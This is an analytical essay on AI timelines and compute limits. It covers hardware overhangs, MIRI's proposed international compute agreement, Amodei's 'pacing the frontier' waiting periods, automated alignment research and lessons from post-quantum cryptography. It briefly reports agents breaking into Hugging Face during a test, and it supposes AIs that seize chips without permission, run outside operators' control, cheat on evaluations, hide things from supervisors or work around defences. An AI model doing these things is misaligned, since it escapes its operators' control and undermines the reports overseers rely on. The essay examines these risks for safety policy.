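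Even a perfect design improves only the chips that factories make afterwards. Suppose factories produce half as many chips in a year as the world already has. With the old design, total computing power rises by 50%. If the new chips are four times as fast, it triples. That is a large gain, but less than the fourfold speedup might suggest, and it assumes that factories switch to the new design at the start of the year.

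Taking over chips already running is faster still. An AI company could stop serving customers and use all its chips for research, or rent chips from other companies. An AI acting against its makers' wishes might take over chips without permission. Chan and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in 2026. The agents sought private information, not computing power, but Chan and colleagues think more capable systems might keep running on computers outside their operators' control.

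A company that owned a tenth of the world's AI chips could increase its supply at most tenfold by getting all the others, and could do so only once. Training one large model on all of them would be difficult, because it requires fast connections between the chips, and the added chips would be in data centres all over the world. They would be much more useful for running separate copies of an existing AI. A successor too large for the company's own data centres might still have to wait for new ones to be built.

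## How much time this leaves for friendly AI theory

If researchers found a workable design for human-level AI ten years before anyone had the hardware to run it, they would know what kind of system was coming and could spend those years working out how to make it safe. On this hopeful argument, slow progress in chips protects people by giving researchers more time to develop the theory of safe AI.

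The argument assumes that people recognise the design as the right one, because otherwise they won't know what to study. It also assumes that they can make progress on safety without running the AI, and that they spend the time doing so instead of looking for a design that needs less hardware.

### The wait under each view

The hopeful argument fits best with the view that hardware arrives last. But Moravec never claimed that anyone would have a finished design before the hardware arrived, since he expected programs to improve along with the machines. Cotra came closer to that claim, because she thought the training methods of 2020 would probably be enough with far more compute. Anyone who agreed with her had something definite to study, although people can learn little from a training method about how the trained system will behave.

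Fast growth also makes long waits unlikely. If compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, as in the earlier illustration of the wait formula, a design would have to wait ten years only if it needed 15¹⁰ (nearly 600 billion) times more compute than anyone has. If compute doubled every two years and efficiency didn't improve, a factor of 32 would be enough.

If a design were 600 billion times too large for existing machines, nobody could test it at anything like full size. AI researchers also can't check such a design on paper, the way Gallager could check his codes. So the designs that would give the longest warning are also the hardest to recognise as correct.

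If the hardware is ready before the design is discovered, human-level AI could be built without waiting for better computers. Safety researchers would have to do their work before the discovery, without knowing what the design will be. Some general results might carry over, such as ways to detect deception, but nobody could test them on that design in advance. The surplus computing power, called a hardware overhang, could then shorten the time between the first human-level AI and far more capable ones.

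If ideas and hardware advance together, safety researchers have a short period to study each generation of systems while developers build the next. They can at least learn from real systems, but the first dangerous generation may differ from the one before it in some way they haven't studied.

On any of these views, a design that people believe in will attract competitors who want to run it sooner. At the rates above, a design that needs 1,000 times the available compute could be run in 2.6 years, or in 1.8 years if extra effort raises the yearly gain in efficiency from 3x to 10x. Publishing a promising design could therefore shorten the delay before it can be implemented.

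### Finishing the theory before building

The Singularity Institute, now MIRI, once hoped to complete a theory of Friendly AI and then use it to build the first human-level AI. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala examined this plan in *Evaluating the Feasibility of SI's Plan* (2013). The institute's supporters thought that safety had to be part of the basic design, and that the theory would therefore also give them an advantage in building the system.

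Fox and Sotala doubted that the institute would finish first. Teams that accepted imperfect rules of thumb could move faster, and even a perfect theoretical design would need compromises to run on a real computer. The proof of its safety might contain a mistake. Fox and Sotala wanted more work on imperfect safety measures for the imperfect systems that other people were likely to build. But they accepted that the institute's plan might be the best option, despite its poor odds, if any AI built by rules of thumb was bound to improve itself rapidly and end in disaster.

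They were right about the competition. By 2026 several companies had built highly capable AI without anything like the theory the institute wanted. A hardware shortage could have helped the institute only if it slowed those companies more than it slowed the theorists.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that people with more hardware need less understanding to build a machine intelligence. They can use brute force instead, which he thought would probably be more dangerous. Slow improvement in chips would hold back brute force more than it would hold back theorists who work with pencil and paper.

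He also thought that faster hardware would bring AI sooner and create a larger overhang. People would then have less opportunity to respond during an intelligence explosion or to limit how much hardware an AI could reach. Small projects, which he expected to care less about safety, would have a better chance of winning. He thought a fast transition would make it more likely that a single decision-maker would end up in charge, which he saw as an advantage, but he thought faster hardware was bad overall.

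Current AI fits his description of brute force quite well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) explains that an automated process sets the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice. It's less clear that slower hardware would have led to AI that people understood. Sutton's examples suggest that programs containing more human knowledge often worked worse, so researchers might have had weaker AI for longer.

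Waiting also has drawbacks. Bostrom accepted that people alive today might prefer faster progress, because advanced AI could save some of them from dying. *Superintelligence 27* also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei, which starts from the fact that we see no alien civilisations. Something seems to stop almost every planet from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. A hostile superintelligence is a poor explanation, since it would probably spread through space itself and be visible. The obstacle may therefore be some other danger that comes before AI, in which case extra years without AI are riskier than Bostrom assumed. The argument is very speculative, because the obstacle could equally be the origin of life, which is already behind us.

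### Safety research on real systems

Many researchers now doubt that anyone can do much useful safety work before the systems exist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly. He compares using those models to study the risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has a commercial interest in the view that people needed to build stronger models first. But some errors do stay hidden until a system runs, as Richardson's impossible weather forecast showed.

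Researchers can now test ways to correct bad behaviour in real models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to look for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful instructions hidden in a document. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the experiments used small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters.

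For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A second AI checked the code for cheating, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

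share = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined several tests by taking the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them together, so a method that failed to improve even one test got a total of zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

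For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further checks also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Agents that tried to improve results on only one test did not find a solution that generalised, so the variety of tests mattered.

The comparison with people is less reliable, though the difference looks dramatic. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents' method closed 85% of the gap and the human idea 20%. But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues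 don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

Those 150 attempts would have needed only about 75 hours of training time on one chip, apart from running the tests and the agents. So a shortage of hardware would hardly affect this kind of safety research once good models exist. But creating Claude Opus 4.8 took an enormous amount of compute, so nobody could have used such agents during an early wait for hardware.

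The method also requires a problem that researchers can measure. An earlier 2026 study from Anthropic concluded that designing good evaluations was replacing finding and testing ideas as the difficult part of alignment research. The agents in that study also found unexpected ways to cheat.

There is no reliable test for some of the most important questions, such as whether a system much more intelligent than its supervisors is hiding something. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that research on such questions will contain errors nobody notices, and that many studies may share the same ones. AI researchers with the same training and data are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of missing a danger. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10% if they all make the same errors.

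### How cryptographers used a long wait

Cryptographers have had a wait much like the one in the hopeful argument. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for factoring large numbers efficiently on a quantum computer. This method would break RSA, a widely used form of encryption that depends on such factoring being too hard for any computer. But nobody had a quantum computer that could run the method on numbers of the size RSA uses.

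Cryptographers could recognise the threat immediately, because Shor had shown mathematically that his method worked. They could also develop defences, known as post-quantum cryptography, without a quantum computer. These are encryption methods that run on ordinary machines and rely on problems that seem hard even for quantum computers.

Researchers could even use ordinary computers to discover that a defence was bad. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for new standards. One candidate, SIKE, survived several years of examination until 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST published its first three finished standards in 2024, and none was based on SIKE.

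The wait was long enough to produce standards, but people were slow to use it. NIST's competition began 22 years after Shor's discovery, and the first standards followed eight years later. A draft NIST timetable would discourage the use of vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid it after 2035, 41 years after the discovery. Even that may be too late for some secrets, because somebody can record an encrypted message now and read it once a large enough quantum computer exists.

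Meanwhile, better methods have reduced the hardware an attacker needs. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a common form of RSA would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the estimate to less than a million. Both papers assumed the same hardware speed and error rate, so the whole reduction came from better methods.

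Part of it came from overturning the common assumption that factoring a 2,048-bit number requires at least 2,048 reliable qubits, each made from many unreliable physical ones. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to use little more than half as many reliable qubits, by working with remainders and keeping only part of the result. But their method needed about 2 trillion of one resource-intensive operation, compared with 3 billion in the 2019 estimate. Gidney reduced this to 6.5 billion while using about 1,400 reliable qubits. He also found ways to store idle qubits more efficiently.

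The smaller machine would have to run for longer, about five days instead of eight hours. The total work therefore fell by only a third, from 160 million qubit-hours to about 107 million. But the number of qubits needed, which largely determines when somebody can build the machine, fell more than twentyfold.

No publicly known quantum computer is large enough to do this in 2026. Gidney doesn't expect one by 2030, but he supports NIST's timetable because he would "prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". The same caution applies to AI, because better algorithms could shorten the wait for adequate hardware without warning.

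The comparison with post-quantum cryptography fails in other ways. Cryptographers knew exactly which method threatened them and what a successful defence had to do, while alignment researchers don't know which design will matter and have no agreed mathematical definition of an AI that is safe for people. Post-quantum encryption can replace RSA without anyone building a quantum computer, but a theory of alignment has to work inside the dangerous machine. A misaligned AI might also look for ways around the defence, which a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm won't do by itself.

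### Limiting compute to gain time

If hardware doesn't delay human-level AI for long enough, governments could. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose an international agreement led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or equivalent computing power, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

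Better algorithms would make the limit less effective over time. If they triple efficiency each year, then two years from now a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes nine times as much compute today. The table shows how many years would pass before a permitted run could produce a dangerous AI, depending on how much compute such an AI would need with today's methods.

| Compute needed with today's methods | Efficiency rises 1.5x a year | 3x a year | 10x a year |
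|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²⁷ | 17 years | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| 10²⁹ | 28 years | 10.5 years | 5 years |

This is the wait formula with no growth in hardware. The last row uses Forethought's assumption about the first AI as good as the best humans, but nobody knows the true figure. Other proposals set different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that give a number for the largest permitted training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. At 3x a year, that thousandfold difference amounts to about six years.

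The limit on unmonitored chips would become less effective too. At the same rate, a single H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues point out that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring those might be both impossible and wrong. One discovery could also shorten the wait by years at once. For example, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, according to an estimate they cite, which equals almost two years of progress at 3x a year.

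They therefore want to restrict research as well as training. They admit that this is normally a bad idea and try to limit the restrictions to work that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement impossible to verify. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could use interviews and whistleblower protections to check what they were doing.

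The limit might last longer than the table suggests. If most efficiency gains help only at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found, they would slow once training runs stopped growing. But Barnett, who also helped write the proposal, found that about half of the innovations he studied could have been developed on eight H100s, and the agreement would leave a group of chips twice that size unmonitored. So restricting research looks necessary if the wait is meant to last for decades, and it is probably the hardest part to enforce.

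Compute limits would be least effective if only ideas are missing. If Byrnes is right that a gaming PC would be enough once people knew how to build a human-level AI, monitoring large data centres might delay the discovery but couldn't stop people from using it afterwards.

A pause also has to include almost everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They accept that there isn't yet enough political support for the agreement they propose.

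They want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. One condition they suggest for ending the halt is that the field of alignment research has a years-long record of solving the problems it works on. Their agreement would let people keep using existing models, so researchers could study those, but not the more capable ones that Amodei thinks researchers learn the most from.

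### Whether a pause makes the later jump larger

One objection to pausing is that a hardware overhang would build up while nobody was allowed to train larger models. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a ten-year halt, it would be about 1,000 times larger at the end. People who make this objection would rather keep AI close to the limit of what the hardware allows, so that change comes gradually.

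Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think intelligence probably has thresholds. Humans took over the world quickly on an evolutionary timescale, although the change from apelike ancestors was gradual. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow. The human brain uses about as much power as a light bulb, which suggests to them that AI could become much more efficient.

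They add that hardware freed when training ends could create an overhang even if nobody pauses. Their main reply is that building stronger AI as early as possible does nothing to solve alignment.

These points are good reasons not to race, but they don't show that an overhang is harmless, and a long pause could still make it much larger. Governments could prevent this by limiting chip production too. The MIRI proposal would track new chips but wouldn't stop factories from making them. Scher and colleagues recognise that a country with plenty of chips could break the agreement and build a superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more. Scher and colleagues left dismantling out of the proposal because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

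*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* makes a different objection. Let M be the least hardware that can run any human-level AI, and E the least that can run an ethical one. E can't be smaller than M, because an ethical AI is one kind of AI. It is probably larger, because the system needs extra hardware to work out how to avoid harming others. If governments lowered a hardware limit to a level between M and E, they could make things worse, because people could still build a dangerous AI but not an ethical one.

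One commenter replied that the gap makes no difference if an AI built without a solution to alignment has almost no chance of being ethical. The post's author agreed that the argument depends on that chance, and gave 10% as an example of a chance high enough for the gap to matter.

Suppose that under a high limit there is an 80% chance that somebody builds a human-level AI, and a 10% chance that it is ethical if they do. The chance of a dangerous AI is then 72%. A lower limit that falls in the gap would make any AI dangerous, but if it reduced the chance of anyone building one to 50%, the chance of a dangerous AI would also be 50%, so the lower limit would be safer. It would do harm only if the chance of somebody building an AI stayed above 72%, because the 10% of AIs that would have been ethical would now be dangerous too.

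Another reader objected that E isn't fixed. It is effectively infinite today because nobody knows how to build an ethical AI on any machine, but research could lower it, and a ban would give people time to close the gap. The post's author answered that by E he meant the physical minimum with the best possible technology. That minimum may be constant, but the hardware people need with the knowledge they have is more relevant to setting a limit.

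### An extra year or two

In his September essay, Amodei asks for much less time than MIRI does. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers use it to improve alignment. He says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. He wants independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination between companies in democratic countries, and eventually an international agreement.

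The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook". Amodei himself opposes a complete stop, and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone.

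He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would begin with 14 days as an experiment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company also postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. A waiting period sets a minimum for part of the generation time, so by Ord's argument it would help rule out infinitely fast improvement, though not dangerously fast improvement.

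Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time these measures would gain, using a model developed by his organisation, AI Futures. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimates for waiting periods assume that companies observe those periods throughout the acceleration.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
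|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's other research would continue in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days inadequate and compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

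None of these measures provides close to a year. Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI helping the safety researchers. He thinks many years are necessary, and that a slowdown that long would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is too short.

How much time they need depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. Suppose a reliable theory of alignment would take people 30 years. If AIs did four fifths of the work ten times faster, it would still take 8.4 years, including six for the part they couldn't speed up. Finishing in two years would require AIs to do about 94% of the work a hundred times faster than people. The August study suggests that AIs can already do some of the measurable part. MIRI argues that decades are needed because of the rest of the work, where a mistake could go unnoticed until it was too late to correct.
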